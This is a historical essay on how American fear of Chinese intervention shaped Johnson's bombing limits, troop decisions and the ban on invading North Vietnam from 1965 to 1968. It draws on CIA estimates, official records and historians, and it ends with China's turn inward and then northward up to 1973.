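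McNamara later thought mining too dangerous, but in a draft of 1 July 1965 he proposed mining Haiphong and the other ports and destroying the road and rail bridges from China. By 20 July, after a visit to Vietnam, he wanted mining only as a "severe reprisal".

Fear of China mattered more for the airfields, since North Vietnam's fighters might move to Chinese bases if they lost their own, and American pilots might pursue them there. *Probable Communist Reactions to a US Course of Action* (1965), an estimate of 22 September, considered a related danger, that China would send its own aircraft and pilots to North Vietnam. Most of the agencies thought this unlikely once American raids had shown how vulnerable the North's airfields were. The director of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, put the chance at about even. An American president could reasonably have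 bombed the airfields if he accepted the majority's judgment, or spared them if he accepted the director's. Beijing had in fact already declined to send pilots.

The Soviet Union also had a stake in North Vietnam's air defences. *Probable Communist Reactions to Certain US Actions* (June 1965) suggested that Moscow was supplying fighters, light bombers and anti-aircraft missiles partly to deter the Americans from attacking the area around Hanoi and Haiphong. By 1967 McNamara's objection to bombing Phuc Yen, the main fighter base, was more practical. He expected the United States to lose more aircraft in the raids than it would destroy.

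The United States made very little use of B-52s over the North for much of the war, a less visible restriction that Thompson attributes to fear of Chinese intervention. The B-52, a heavy bomber built for nuclear war, could carry about ten times as many bombs as the fighters that flew most of the raids, and it could attack at night and in bad weather. The restriction probably saved many civilians, since B-52s bombed whole areas, but it also left Rolling Thunder dependent on clear skies, which North Vietnam lacked for about half the year.

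### Oil, airfields and the railways from China

The CIA's intelligence estimate *Probable Communist Reactions to a US Course of Action* (10 December 1965) examined a sequence of heavier attacks in which the United States would first bomb the main oil depots, then power plants, airfields and transport routes, and finally mine the ports. Over the next two years Johnson approved the bombing in roughly that order, but he did not approve mining the ports. He took each step long after the Joint Chiefs had asked for it, and China was seldom the reason for the delay.

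The Joint Chiefs proposed attacks on oil depots and other valuable targets in September 1965. McNamara, who had just told Congress that such attacks risked escalation, rejected the plan as dangerous. On 28 December Richard Helms, a senior CIA official, estimated that neither China nor the Soviet Union would actively enter the war if the United States bombed the oil system. By March 1966 McNamara favoured hitting most of the depots. Johnson put off the decision because of a political crisis in South Vietnam, then approved the raids at the end of May. Harold Wilson, the British prime minister, then urged him to reconsider, and Rusk asked for a delay while a Canadian diplomat visited Hanoi. Bad weather and a leak to the press delayed the raids for a few more days.

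Johnson was still hesitating on the morning of 28 June, when McNamara telephoned for permission to go ahead with the raids. Johnson asked what would happen if a bomb hit a Soviet tanker at Haiphong. McNamara expected a very strong protest but no military action, and added that intelligence analysts did not expect any even if the United States mined the harbour. Johnson also wondered whether the raids would gain enough to justify the trouble they would cause in the Senate. In the long extracts the State Department has printed, the two men discuss the Soviets, the senators and the morale of American troops, but not China.

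The raids took place on 29 June. Time reported that they had destroyed 75 to 80 per cent of the two main depots and left North Vietnam with enough oil for only eight weeks. A month later, military intelligence found that the bombing had destroyed 70 per cent of the country's large storage tanks but only 7 per cent of the oil the North Vietnamese had dispersed around the country, much of it in barrels. In September the CIA and military intelligence found no sign of a shortage.

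Helms was right about China. The raids brought a barrage of communist propaganda, and by August analysts thought Hanoi was using them to get more aid from Beijing and Moscow. *Communist Reactions to Certain US Courses of Action*, a later CIA estimate, suggests why the wider effect was so slight. Communist governments had apparently been unsure whether Washington meant to escalate or to keep the bombing limited, and the estimate predicted that only further attacks, on industry, would convince them that Washington had chosen to escalate. Graduated pressure required Hanoi to understand each step as a warning of worse to come. If the estimate was correct, the raids had not conveyed that warning, even though Washington had debated them for nine months.

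In April 1967, Admiral Ulysses S. Grant Sharp, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, asked to bomb all of North Vietnam's airfields. He expected this to drive the North's fighters to bases in China, which he saw as an advantage because Americans could attack them near the border as they entered North Vietnam and again as they returned. He accepted that his pilots would not have permission to follow them into China. Sharp thus wanted to create a situation that analysts in 1964, and Humphrey in his memorandum of February 1965, had treated as a likely route to war with China. He relied on American discipline to keep it from escalating.

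Johnson allowed "small and random harassment strikes" on two airfields, Kep and Hoa Lac. When commanders used sixteen aircraft in the first raids, McNamara worried that they were exceeding their orders. On 1 May American pilots destroyed sixteen fighters on the ground.

A month later, CIA (1967) analysts judged that bombing all the airfields was the part of an expanded air campaign most likely to increase Chinese military involvement. They expected China to respond to heavier attacks on transport with little more than extra anti-aircraft guns and supply troops along the railway to the border. Phuc Yen airfield stayed off the target list in July because there was some evidence, though weak, that advisers from other communist countries were there. Johnson approved an attack for 28 September, then cancelled it because the Romanian prime minister was visiting Hanoi. The raid took place on 24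 October.

By March 1968 American bombs had damaged every North Vietnamese airfield that could handle jets except Gia Lam, Hanoi's civil airport, but China had not sent its fighters into the battle. This suggests that Washington overestimated the danger in 1965, when it treated an attack on any of the airfields as a serious risk. It does not quite refute the CIA's warning, which concerned the loss of all of them.

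Johnson opened parts of the buffer zone to bombing on 9 August 1967. Sharp had asked for 24 targets there and proposed bombing to within six miles of China. Johnson approved ten: four railway bridges, five yards and sidings, and a naval base. He added nine more by early September. The raids were meant to cut the railway from China where trains had been waiting in safety. They could also kill Chinese soldiers, because Chinese railway troops and anti-aircraft gunners had been working in North Vietnam since 1965. Beijing had already accepted such deaths elsewhere in the country, and it did not widen the war in response to the new raids. The Americans estimated that they kept the two main lines from China cut for the first three months of 1968, though the North Vietnamese moved cargo around the breaks.

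### Clashes over Chinese territory

In April 1965, American flights over Hainan, far from the land border, led Mao to cancel the order to hold fire on intruders. The buffer zone could not prevent such incidents, because many American aircraft flew from carriers in the Gulf of Tonkin, which has Hainan on its eastern side.

Mao's decision made American navigation errors more dangerous. Until April, a pilot who strayed over China could expect to fly home. Afterwards, Chinese guns or fighters might attack him, and Washington would have to decide how to respond. China had become firmer about defending its own airspace while it was still vague about what it would do for North Vietnam.

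The most serious incident came in August 1967, soon after Johnson had opened the buffer zone. A fast jet six miles from the border could reach China in well under a minute, and American aircraft crossed into Chinese airspace twice that month. On 21 August, during some of the heaviest bombing of the war, the Chinese shot down two that had strayed off course. Sharp reminded his commanders that they owed their new targets to "our assurance that we can go where we are supposed to go". He worried about both his pilots and losing permission for further strikes. When Johnson approved another target on 30 August, he warned against intruding on China again.

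Neither government took the matter further. Johnson did not retaliate against Chinese airfields, and he kept adding targets in the buffer zone. The incident did not lead to the ground war that Humphrey had feared would follow a clash in the air. It showed that shooting between American and Chinese forces need not spread when the Americans were plainly lost and neither side wanted a larger fight. It did not show how China would have responded if American bombers had attacked its airfields.

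### The Senate hearings of August 1967

The Joint Chiefs had argued since 1964 that gradual bombing would give Hanoi time to adapt. They made this argument to Congress in August 1967, when Senator John Stennis of Mississippi held closed hearings on the air war. Stennis and most of his subcommittee already favoured heavier bombing, and they had heard that McNamara wanted to cut back the attacks in the north.

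Sharp testified that the slow start had let North Vietnam expand its air defences and prepare substitutes for bridges and oil depots before the Americans destroyed them. The Senate Preparedness Investigating Subcommittee's report, *Air War Against North Vietnam* (1967), contains figures that support this argument. Soon after the bombing began, the Joint Chiefs recommended strikes on 94 targets, but civilian leaders rejected the list. In 1966, American aircraft hit only 22 of the 242 targets then on the list. North Vietnam had meanwhile built what the senators called the world's most formidable anti-aircraft defences, which had shot down more than 660 American aircraft.

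The generals wanted above all to close the port of Haiphong, which by McNamara's figures handled perhaps 4,700 of the 5,800 tons that North Vietnam imported each day. They also argued that the existing bombing was saving American lives in the South and that any reduction would lead to more American deaths there.

McNamara answered on 25 August that no amount of bombing could stop the supplies that mattered. North Vietnam's roads, railways and waterways could carry many times what its forces in the South needed, so Hanoi could lose most of that capacity and still keep the war going. If the Americans closed Haiphong, ships could unload into small boats along 400 miles of coast, and more goods could come overland from China. He doubted that heavier raids would break the will of leaders who cared little for their people's comfort or even their lives. The Joint Chiefs had recommended 359 targets,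 and Johnson had approved 302. McNamara said that most of the remaining 57 were too minor to justify losing American pilots, or carried too great a risk of direct confrontation with China or the Soviet Union.

The oil raids partly support both sides. North Vietnam did have time to disperse its fuel, as the generals complained, but it also managed without its main depots, as McNamara's argument would predict. A sudden attack in early 1965 might have hit the oil while it was still in the tanks, but it might equally have caused only a few difficult months until North Vietnam moved its fuel into barrels. The war in the South also needed far fewer supplies then than it did later.

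Most of the testimony concerned the value of a heavier campaign, which is G in the break-even arithmetic. The senators conceded that a Soviet or Chinese reaction to the closing of Haiphong was "a serious and legitimate question", but they did not try to estimate how likely one was, and they urged the government to "take the risks that have to be taken". McNamara too relied mainly on the claim that more bombing would achieve little, which allowed him to oppose it without proving that it would lead to war. He told Dean Acheson, the former secretary of state, that his testimony had been "the truth, but not the whole truth".

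The subcommittee sided with the generals. Johnson had already begun to meet some of their demands, partly to reduce the effect of the hearings, and by November he had approved dozens of new targets around Hanoi and Haiphong. He also lost confidence in McNamara, whose departure became public that month.

Disagreement over the bombing continued after it intensified. By the end of March 1968 American aircraft had struck 331 of 372 authorised targets, and Sharp believed that Hanoi would have been in real trouble without new restrictions. An Air Force study found that the bombing had sharply limited the forces North Vietnam could send south, while a group of scientists working for the Pentagon found no measurable effect on North Vietnam's ability to fight in the South. The official history of the Joint Chiefs of Staff treats the likely results of an unrestricted campaign, including whether it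 would have led to a wider war, as conjecture.

### Why the bombing rose so slowly

Historians have offered several explanations for this gradualism. The pattern of limits on the bombing helps to choose between them, because each motive would have led to different limits. If Washington feared China, it would have kept bombers out of the border strip and away from the airfields. If it feared the Soviet Union, it would have avoided hitting the ships at Haiphong. If it was concerned about allied and world opinion, it would have spared crowded cities. A president anxious about his domestic programme would have avoided anything sudden or conspicuous, wherever it happened. If the bombing was a form of bargaining, Washington would have spared whatever Hanoi valued most.

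Bargaining theory first justified the limits on the bombing, but it explains the later limits less well. In a memorandum of 30 July 1965, McNamara still wanted the bombing to emphasise the threat of future damage and to spare Hanoi a loss of face. That same month, a passage in *Communist and Free World Reactions to a Possible US Course of Action* (1965) warned that such selective bombing might have led Hanoi to underestimate American determination. By May 1967 McNamara and Vance were proposing to shift the bombing southward, though they wrote that they expected no favourable response from Hanoi.

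Kort ranks the Great Society first among Johnson's reasons for restraint, which fits how quietly Johnson escalated. Officials wanted to prevent a "crisis atmosphere" in July 1965, and in 1967 they were still spacing out raids so that the public would not notice an increase. But a wish for calm at home does not explain why the border strip was among the last areas opened to bombing. Domestic politics also pushed Johnson to escalate. Before the oil raids, McNamara told Johnson that he could not keep the support of people who backed the war unless he ordered the raids, and in August 1967 the Senate hearings helped bring about new strikes. Among the allies, Wilson objected within a month of the oil raids but did not stop them.

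Lin (2004), in *China and the Escalation of the Vietnam War*, thinks most historians have treated China as mere background. He argues that the possibility of China intervening if Washington pressed too hard shaped the gradual strategy of early 1965, and that fear of Chinese influence in Southeast Asia was also a reason to fight at all. That second fear appears in the rough weights that John McNaughton, one of McNamara's closest aides, gave to American aims in March 1965: 70 per cent to avoiding a humiliating defeat, 20 per cent to keeping South Vietnam and its neighbours out of Chinese hands, and 10 per cent to a better life for the South Vietnamese.

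The record of how the bombing limits were relaxed supports Lin's view for 1965, when fear of a wider war affected nearly every proposal to bomb further north. The support is weaker for 1966 and 1967. By then intelligence officers mostly expected China to stay out of an expanded air war, and officials argued more about Soviet ships, civilian deaths, peace contacts and American losses. If Johnson had known in 1965 that China would never fight over the bombing, he might well have allowed attacks on the airfields and border railways sooner and used B-52s more freely. He would still have had reasons to spare Haiphong harbour, the target his generals wanted most.

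At the end of January 1968, communist forces attacked towns and cities throughout South Vietnam in the Tet offensive, and the American command asked for some 200,000 more men. William Bundy then reviewed the alternatives, including mining the harbours and all-out bombing. The ambassador in Moscow warned that any serious escalation outside South Vietnam would bring a strong Soviet response. But in a memorandum of 29 February, Bundy expected no unacceptable reaction from Moscow or Beijing to any of the courses he considered except an invasion of North Vietnam.

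## Why American troops never invaded North Vietnam

The exception for an invasion in William Bundy's memorandum of February 1968 reflected a long-held view. Since 1964 American officials had considered an invasion of North Vietnam the step most likely to bring in a Chinese army, and by 1968 it was almost the only step they still thought would. But they used the word "invasion" for operations of very different sizes, and China was a greater concern in some of these than in others.

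### Hanoi, the coast or Laos

The largest operation anyone proposed was a march on Hanoi to destroy the communist government. Its loudest advocate was Nguyen Cao Ky, the air force officer who became South Vietnam's prime minister in June 1965. The Office of the Historian's *Notes of Meeting* records that at the White House on 21 July 1965, Henry Cabot Lodge, whom Johnson was about to send back to Saigon as ambassador, dismissed the talk of marching north as propaganda. On 27 August the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent McNamara a strategy for "terminating the war" on terms that would satisfy Washington and Saigon. They wanted heavier air and naval attacks on the North but did not ask to occupy it.

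In early 1968 General William Westmoreland, the American commander in South Vietnam, hoped to land troops a short way north of the 17th parallel in an amphibious "hook" around the demilitarized zone. The landing would have struck the bases from which North Vietnamese troops entered the South. The CIA's *Communist Reactions to Certain US Military Operations in Vietnam* considers an even smaller step, ground operations in and near the northern part of the zone, which lay on Hanoi's side of the line.

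American troops could also have blocked the Ho Chi Minh Trail in Laos without entering North Vietnam. In March 1965 General Harold Johnson, the Army's chief of staff, suggested using four American and allied divisions to stop infiltration along the demilitarized zone and across Laos to the Mekong River. Westmoreland wanted something similar, and the Office of the Historian's index to the 1967 documents lists his proposed incursions into Laos and Cambodia.

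China was probably a smaller obstacle to sending American troops into Laos than into North Vietnam. The Ho Chi Minh Trail ran through southern Laos, far from the Chinese border, though Chinese officials had warned in 1964 against sending a division of Marines into the country. There was also a diplomatic objection, since Laos was officially neutral. Its prime minister, Souvanna Phouma, tolerated secret American operations there because he could deny knowing about them, which would have been almost impossible with four divisions.

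### The troop decision of July 1965

In July 1965 McNamara asked Johnson to raise American strength in South Vietnam to about 175,000 men. In the memorandum (McNamara, 1965, *Robert S. McNamara's Advice to President Johnson in 1965*), he predicted that China would probably not send regular ground forces or aircraft as long as American and South Vietnamese troops stayed out of the North and their aircraft did not attack China. He thought China might still send "volunteers" if the Soviet Union became more active in North Vietnam, to keep Moscow from gaining the leading position there.

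Johnson's advisers met on 21 July to discuss the plan. Before the president came in, McNamara said he worried that the United States was building such a large army that Hanoi might expect an invasion. McGeorge Bundy said public statements would make clear that the Americans were not trying to take over the North. McNamara thought American actions had to show it too.

That afternoon Ball argued that the United States could not win and that there was still a great danger of Chinese intervention. He showed Johnson a chart of American casualties and public support during the Korean War. He warned that as casualties rose in Vietnam, the pressure to "strike at the jugular" of North Vietnam would become very great, so he did not think a promise to stay out of the North would protect Johnson for long. Rusk did not expect heavy casualties unless China intervened. Lodge thought staying out of Vietnam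 was more likely to lead to a world war, and Johnson gives much the same reason for going ahead in *Johnson Recalls His Decision to Commit Troops*.

The next day President Johnson met the Joint Chiefs and asked whether such a large commitment would bring China into the war. General Harold Johnson said he did not think so. The president replied that MacArthur had not thought so either. On 25 July, at Camp David, Clark Clifford, a Washington lawyer who advised the president informally, warned him that China would send volunteers if North Vietnam ran short of men.

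Johnson approved the troops anyway. At that point fear of China limited where American soldiers could go more than how many went. *Communist and Free World Reactions to a Possible US Course of Action*, which the intelligence agencies completed on 23 July, assumes that no major American force would threaten or appear to threaten the 17th parallel. Under that condition, the analysts did not expect China to send combat troops. They thought the buildup would make Hanoi worry about an invasion wherever the Americans were stationed, but that Hanoi would ask for Chinese combat troops only if an invasion seemed clearly imminent.

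### The promise to leave Hanoi's government alone

William Bundy explained the limit in a television interview a few days after Johnson announced the new troops. Press' *U.S. Aims in Vietnam* (1965) summarises the interview. Bundy doubted that China would enter the war in the near future, but he said the chance "might become very great" if the United States sought to overthrow the government in Hanoi.

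Bundy was giving Americans a reason for restraint, but his statement could also reassure Beijing. A senior official had said openly that Washington expected China to fight for the survival of the North Vietnamese government. This made the American promise not to destroy that government easier to believe, because the United States had a selfish reason to keep it as well as goodwill. Chinese leaders could also see that their warnings had worked. They had less reason to intervene early, as they might have done if they thought an American army would invade the North whatever they did.

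Johnson gave Moscow a similar assurance. On 21 July, the day of the White House meeting, Averell Harriman told Kosygin on the president's authority that American military action would go no further than stopping the aggression directed from Hanoi. According to the State Department, Kosygin answered that a political settlement would keep the 17th parallel as the dividing line. The Soviets seem to have believed this assurance. In March 1968 CIA analysts thought Moscow had never considered the risk of being drawn into the war very high, mainly because American aims were clearly limited to defending the South. Chinese leaders were more suspicious, as the American consulate in Hong Kong had noticed in 1966.

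The American promise not to invade made it safer for Hanoi to send troops south. On 21 July Johnson asked why Ho Chi Minh would not match another 100,000 Americans with 100,000 men of his own. Wheeler gave even odds that more North Vietnamese would come, but said Ho would be foolhardy to put a quarter of his army in the South because that would leave him exposed at home. That danger depended on the threat of an invasion, and the same officials had spent part of the morning discussing how to show that there would be none. China's secret promise of troops that June gave Hanoi further protection. By March 1968 the CIA's analysts thought Hanoi was unlikely to see an unacceptable risk to its home defences in sending two or three more divisions south.

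Johnson's assurances that he would not invade North Vietnam may therefore have helped keep Chinese soldiers out of the war, but also freed Hanoi to send more of its own soldiers south. He could have kept Hanoi uncertain by not ruling out an invasion, but Beijing would then have been uncertain too.

### How analysts rated the danger

The most definite forecast of Chinese intervention came in August 1966, after the raids on North Vietnam's oil depots. The CIA's *Current Chinese Communist Intentions in the Vietnam Situation* (1966) judged that China "would almost certainly intervene" if the North were invaded or its government seemed likely to collapse. Chen Yi had recently warned that heavier bombing of Hanoi and Haiphong together with an invasion would bring China in. The analysts estimated that 25,000 to 45,000 Chinese were already in North Vietnam and thought China might soon move some infantry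 there in case of an invasion. The director of the National Security Agency thought the intelligence was too thin to support any estimate of the number already there.

The same analysts saw strong reasons for China to stay out of the war as it then stood. They found no sign of large troop movements toward the border. The Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign against his opponents in the party and state, was throwing the country into disorder. Chinese leaders also had to consider that a wider war might become nuclear and the Soviet Union might not help them.

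The forecasts became slightly less firm as the disorder in China grew. In a memorandum of 6 February 1967 (reproduced in The Black Vault, 1967), analysts called China's reactions largely unpredictable. They did not expect it to send ground troops unless Beijing believed that North Vietnam was disintegrating or that an invasion was imminent. By April, in the CIA's *Communist Policy and the Next Phase in Vietnam* (1967), they wrote that China would "probably" enter the war in such a case.

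Sherman Kent, chairman of the board that issued the April paper, had tried a few years earlier to attach numbers to such words. On his scale "almost certain" meant about 93 per cent and "probable" about 75 per cent. The intelligence agencies never formally adopted the scale, so these figures are only a rough guide to what the analysts meant. By the break-even arithmetic, an invasion would have been worthwhile in 1966 only if the value of victory exceeded 93 per cent of the harm from a war with China, and in 1967 only if it exceeded 75 per cent. Johnson did not value South Vietnam anywhere near that highly, so the change from "almost certain" to "probable" would hardly have mattered.

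The second condition, the collapse of the government in Hanoi, makes it harder to say where an American invasion would have brought China in. China might have tolerated a landing near the 17th parallel, but if the landing succeeded so well that the government began to fall, the analysts expected China to intervene anyway. They admitted that such a collapse would be hard to foresee. They also thought Hanoi might negotiate with the Americans to avoid a Chinese occupation. If so, Hanoi's fear of its own ally gave Washington some protection, as Walt Rostow had hoped in 1963.

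China might also have intervened before any invasion. The April paper judged it possible, though not likely, that if the United States mined North Vietnam's harbours, Beijing would take this as a sign that an invasion was coming and would prefer to intervene at a time of its own choosing. On this reasoning, a promise not to invade had to be convincing enough that China would still believe it after each new escalation at sea and in the air.

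None of these papers from 1966 and 1967 addresses whether a landing on North Vietnam's southern coast would be safer than a march on Hanoi, although the estimate of May 1964 had mentioned troops moving "well into" the North. Chinese planners did make the distinction, according to Erik Villard, a US Army historian writing for HistoryNet. If the Americans invaded only the lower part of North Vietnam, China would send as much military aid as the North Vietnamese army needed to repel them. Mao was prepared to send combat units if the Americans entered the upper part or began bombing southern China. China also kept its support troops away from the demilitarized zone, so a landing there would probably not have encountered them. Villard relies on research that Chinese scholars first published in the mid-1990s. Some later writers use such evidence to argue for a limited invasion, but Johnson did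 not have it.

### Westmoreland's request of 1967

By the spring of 1967, Westmoreland had more than 400,000 men and wanted up to 200,000 more. He came to Washington in April and told Johnson that the United States was fighting a war of attrition. In extracts from the record printed in Rolling Thunder Remembered's *Ripple Salvo… #418*, he asks for another two and a third divisions and says that the troops he already has will not lose. At the same meeting, Wheeler told the president that the United States might wish to attack North Vietnam on the ground and might have to move against enemy units in Laos and Cambodia. The Pentagon Papers record that Johnson asked at what point the enemy would call for volunteers, and that Westmoreland replied, "That is a good question."

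In *Future Actions in Vietnam* (1967), a memorandum for Johnson dated 19 May, McNamara's office argued against the request for 200,000 more men. Sending them would require congressional approval to call up the reserves, and would add about 500,000 men to the armed forces and some $10 billion to the next defence budget. The office predicted that such an effort would bring a "virtual certainty of irresistible pressures" to attack the sanctuaries in Laos and Cambodia, bomb more heavily and blockade the North. It also expected eventual pressure to invade North Vietnam and seize the infiltration routes.

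Ball had predicted in 1965 that rising casualties would lead to an invasion, and McNamara's staff expected mobilisation to have the same effect. Fear of China had at first kept American troops out of certain places, but it was now a reason to limit their numbers everywhere. The drafters also had simpler objections, since the money and the call-up would have been hard to get through Congress even if China had promised to stay out of the war.

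CIA analysts believed that sending more troops would at least accomplish more than heavier bombing. In a memorandum that The Black Vault reproduces, they argued that Hanoi expected the fighting in the South to decide the war and so would see a large American reinforcement as the greater threat. On 13 July 1967, Johnson said that Westmoreland, McNamara and Wheeler all agreed on an acceptable number, according to the Office of the Historian's *Notes of Meeting* (1967). He compromised on a new ceiling of 525,000 men, which did not require a reserve call-up, and did not lift the ban on invading the North.

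### Nuclear planning for Khe Sanh

In January 1968 North Vietnamese troops surrounded the Marine base at Khe Sanh, in the northwest corner of South Vietnam. Johnson feared another Dien Bien Phu, and his commanders began planning to use nuclear weapons if the base was about to fall. According to Literary Hub's *There's More to the Story of LBJ's Contemplation of Nuking Vietnam*, Westmoreland met other commanders in Okinawa that month to consider a secret plan called Fracture Jaw.

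Milonopoulos (2018), in *How Close Did the United States Actually Get to Using Nuclear Weapons*, uses papers in Johnson's presidential library to reconstruct what followed. On 31 January Robert Ginsburgh, a military aide on the White House staff, wrote to Wheeler that the question of tactical nuclear weapons would come up if the situation at Khe Sanh became desperate. The next day Wheeler asked Westmoreland and Sharp whether there were suitable targets. Sharp answered that planning was already "well underway".

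Rostow, by then Johnson's national security adviser, raised the subject of nuclear weapons with him on 2 February. He did not mention the group in Okinawa, writing only that the president should not find himself in a crisis where the generals asked for such weapons. Johnson telephoned Wheeler that evening. Westmoreland then sent word that he should not need nuclear weapons in the present situation, but that they or chemical agents would be "active candidates" if the situation near the demilitarized zone changed dramatically. On 3 February Rostow took the blame for letting Ginsburgh raise the matter.

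On 7 February Sharp called the Okinawa group's plan sound and asked Westmoreland to speed up his part of it. Two days later Senator Eugene McCarthy, who was challenging Johnson for the Democratic nomination, said in an interview that he knew of demands for tactical nuclear weapons in Vietnam. Senator William Fulbright wrote to Rusk the same day about a group of nuclear specialists who had visited South Vietnam. Johnson was furious, and on 10 February he questioned Rostow and McNamara, who assured him that there were no nuclear weapons in South Vietnam. Wheeler told Sharp that day not to forward any plans, and on 12 February Sharp ordered Westmoreland to stop planning.

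The National Interest's *The U.S. Military Looked at Using Nuclear or Chemical Weapons*, drawing on a book by the historian Michael Beschloss, reports that President Johnson ended the planning as soon as he heard of it, because holding Khe Sanh was not worth the risk of bringing China into the war. The timing does not fit Milonopoulos's chronology, in which at least a week passed between Rostow's first memorandum and the order to stop. Tom Johnson, an aide who took notes at the president's meetings, gives some support to the claim about China. In a 2018 New York Times report preserved by News Sniffer, he recalled that the president feared a wider war that the Chinese would enter, as they had in Korea.

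That recollection dates from fifty years later. The February 1968 papers that Milonopoulos quotes show that Johnson was angry that his officers had gone further than he knew, and worried about the newspapers. He also had earlier advice against using nuclear weapons. The CIA in 1966 and a Pentagon-funded study in 1967 had both found that the political damage would far outweigh the small military benefit. Fear of China was probably one of several reasons Johnson stopped the planning, and he would very likely have stopped it without that fear.

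Nuclear weapons also made an invasion more frightening. In the Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Weapons & the Vietnam War*, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald explains that when military planners after Korea said "never again", they meant the United States should never again fight a land war against China without nuclear weapons. If American troops had marched north and China had intervened, Johnson could therefore have expected his generals to ask for the weapons he had just refused to let them plan for. A war with China would then have been far more destructive than the one in Korea.

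### Clifford's questions after Tet

Westmoreland and Wheeler saw the Tet offensive as a chance to change the strategy and enlarge the army. If Johnson called up the reserves and sent about 206,000 more men, Westmoreland hoped to attack the sanctuaries in Laos and Cambodia and land troops north of the demilitarized zone. Johnson asked a group of advisers under Clifford, who succeeded McNamara as secretary of defense on 1 March 1968, to study the request.

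Clifford, who had supported the war since the end of 1965, began by asking the generals simple questions. Robinson summarises their answers in *From the Korean to the Vietnam Wars*. Nobody could say whether 200,000 more men would win the war or how many more it would take after that. The enemy could, and probably would, match the increase. When Clifford asked for the plan for victory, Wheeler told him bluntly that there was none and cited the restrictions on the war, a main reason for which was fear of Chinese intervention. The United States could only wear the enemy down until he gave up, and Wheeler would not guess how long that would take.

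In a 1969 article, Clifford explained Johnson's restrictions on the war. Johnson had forbidden an invasion of North Vietnam because it could bring in China under the two countries' pact. He had forbidden the mining of Haiphong because a mine might sink a Soviet ship, and he had kept American troops out of Laos and Cambodia because going in would spread the war without any clear advantage. By this account, China was the main reason only for the ban on invasion, but that ban had protected North Vietnam's government and home army.

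CIA analysts who studied the proposed reinforcement that March did not expect China to respond directly even to 200,000 more Americans, as long as the troops stayed in the South. They also doubted that the reinforcement would help much. The United States would have 133 combat battalions against as many as 217 communist ones. The American battalions were two or three times as large, but Hanoi would probably still consider its numbers sufficient. RallyPoint's *Task force sends memo to the president* records the advice that Clifford's group drafted on 4 March, which was to send 22,000 men and decide about the other 185,000 later, depending on events. Johnson sent fewer than 22,000.

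### Troops, reserves and the home front

In *LBJ's Flawed Plan*, Wawro dismisses as nonsense the suggestion in Wheeler's answer that the United States could have won if Johnson had let it invade. He argues that Washington examined attacks on Laos, Cambodia and North Vietnam and rejected them all as unfeasible. The American force peaked at 543,000 in 1969, but never more than 80,000 of them were combat troops, too few even for South Vietnam. The rest had to supply and maintain the army. McNamara complained in 1968 that only 50,000 or 60,000 of his 1.2 million people in and around Southeast Asia were fighting.

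An American army that reached Hanoi would also have had to occupy the North. In the South, the Americans could not control the countryside even with an allied government, however weak, and several hundred thousand local soldiers. They would have had neither in the North, where the communists had governed since 1954 and had already outlasted the French.

Wawro's argument is strong for the army Johnson had, but Johnson had chosen its size. He could have called up the reserves in 1965, as McNamara recommended. Fear of China does not explain why he refused, because the analysts who predicted in July 1965 that China would send no combat troops were already assuming a call-up of about 225,000 reservists. In the University of Virginia Press' *The War Bells Have Rung*, the historian George Herring points instead to the Great Society. In 1968 money and public patience were even more limited. Clifford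 once suggested calling up reserves, training them and deciding later whether to send them, according to the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1964-1968, Volume VI, Vietnam, January-August 1968*.

Public opinion is harder to count as a reason for or against an invasion. Many Americans wanted either to win or to get out, but Ball's chart of the Korean War showed how far support could fall as casualties rose.

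The shortage of troops and Laotian neutrality would probably have been enough to stop Johnson from approving the cut through Laos, even without any danger from China. The landing north of the 17th parallel is the hardest case to judge, because it needed fewer men than a march on Hanoi and Washington never learned how China would have responded. Officials from McNamara in 1965 to William Bundy in 1968 named China first among the reasons against a full invasion. They had so little doubt about the danger that they seldom asked what else an invasion would require. At the meeting of 21 July 1965, nobody estimated how many men it would take to hold North Vietnam, because nobody there was proposing to occupy it.

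## What changed as the danger from China receded, 1966–1973

If fear of China held the United States back, American leaders should have escalated more freely once China became less likely to fight. That happened after 1966, and the war went on for years afterward, so the period is a rough test of how much the fear had mattered. Richard Nixon, who succeeded Johnson in January 1969, mined Haiphong and sent B-52s over Hanoi in 1972, and China stayed out. But by then North Vietnam was fighting a different kind of war, and the timing of Nixon's escalations did not closely match the decline in the danger.

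### China turns inward, then north

The Cultural Revolution began in May 1966 and soon made China less able to protect North Vietnam. Beijing recalled every ambassador but one, and disorder close to civil war in the southern provinces delayed weapons shipments to Vietnam, as Radchenko describes. Using Chinese treaty records, Shao and Zhang show in *Reassessment of Beijing’s economic and military aid to Hanoi’s War, 1964–75* that Beijing delivered only a sixth of the 600 million yuan in economic aid it promised in 1966.

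Chinese railway troops also tried to spread the Cultural Revolution among the Vietnamese, which Hanoi resented. In 1967 Nguyen Van Vinh, a senior North Vietnamese party official, said that his side did not fear the Americans but did "fear the Chinese comrades". This mattered for deterrence because China had promised to send troops if Hanoi asked, and a government that feared its ally would wait longer before asking.

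At first, the turmoil in China did not reduce its presence in Vietnam. Aid recovered in 1967, and the number of Chinese troops in the North peaked that year at about 170,000. Even as the troop presence grew, American analysts were making their forecasts of intervention slightly less firm, because they gave more weight to the disorder inside China.

The Chinese troops left after Mao and Hanoi fell out over negotiations. In April 1968, after the Tet offensive, Hanoi agreed to talk to Washington without consulting Beijing. That November, Mao suggested to Pham Van Dong, North Vietnam's prime minister, that China might take some of its men home. Shao and Zhang read this as a sign of displeasure, though the American bombing had just stopped and gunners and repair crews had less to do. The withdrawal was complete by July 1970, after which an American army could have advanced on Hanoi without having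 to fight Chinese troops on the way. The Chinese who left in August 1973 were probably mine-sweepers who had arrived in 1972.

By 1969 China's leaders were more worried about the Soviet Union than about the United States. Soviet forces in the Far East had been growing since 1965, and in August 1968 the Soviet army invaded Czechoslovakia, a fellow communist state. In March 1969 Chinese and Soviet border troops fought over Zhenbao, a river island on China's northeastern frontier, and for a time a Soviet invasion seemed possible at any moment. Mao told Chen Yi on 22 March that China was isolated and that it would be better to relax tensions.

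A war with the United States would now have been more dangerous for China, since it might have had to fight the Soviet Union at the same time. But Mao most feared a joint attack, with the Soviets coming from the north and the Americans from North Vietnam. Zhou later described a similar attack from two sides when he explained why China had entered the Korean War. So the Soviet threat made China less likely to fight over the bombing of North Vietnam, but it may not have made Mao more willing to accept an American army on his southern border.

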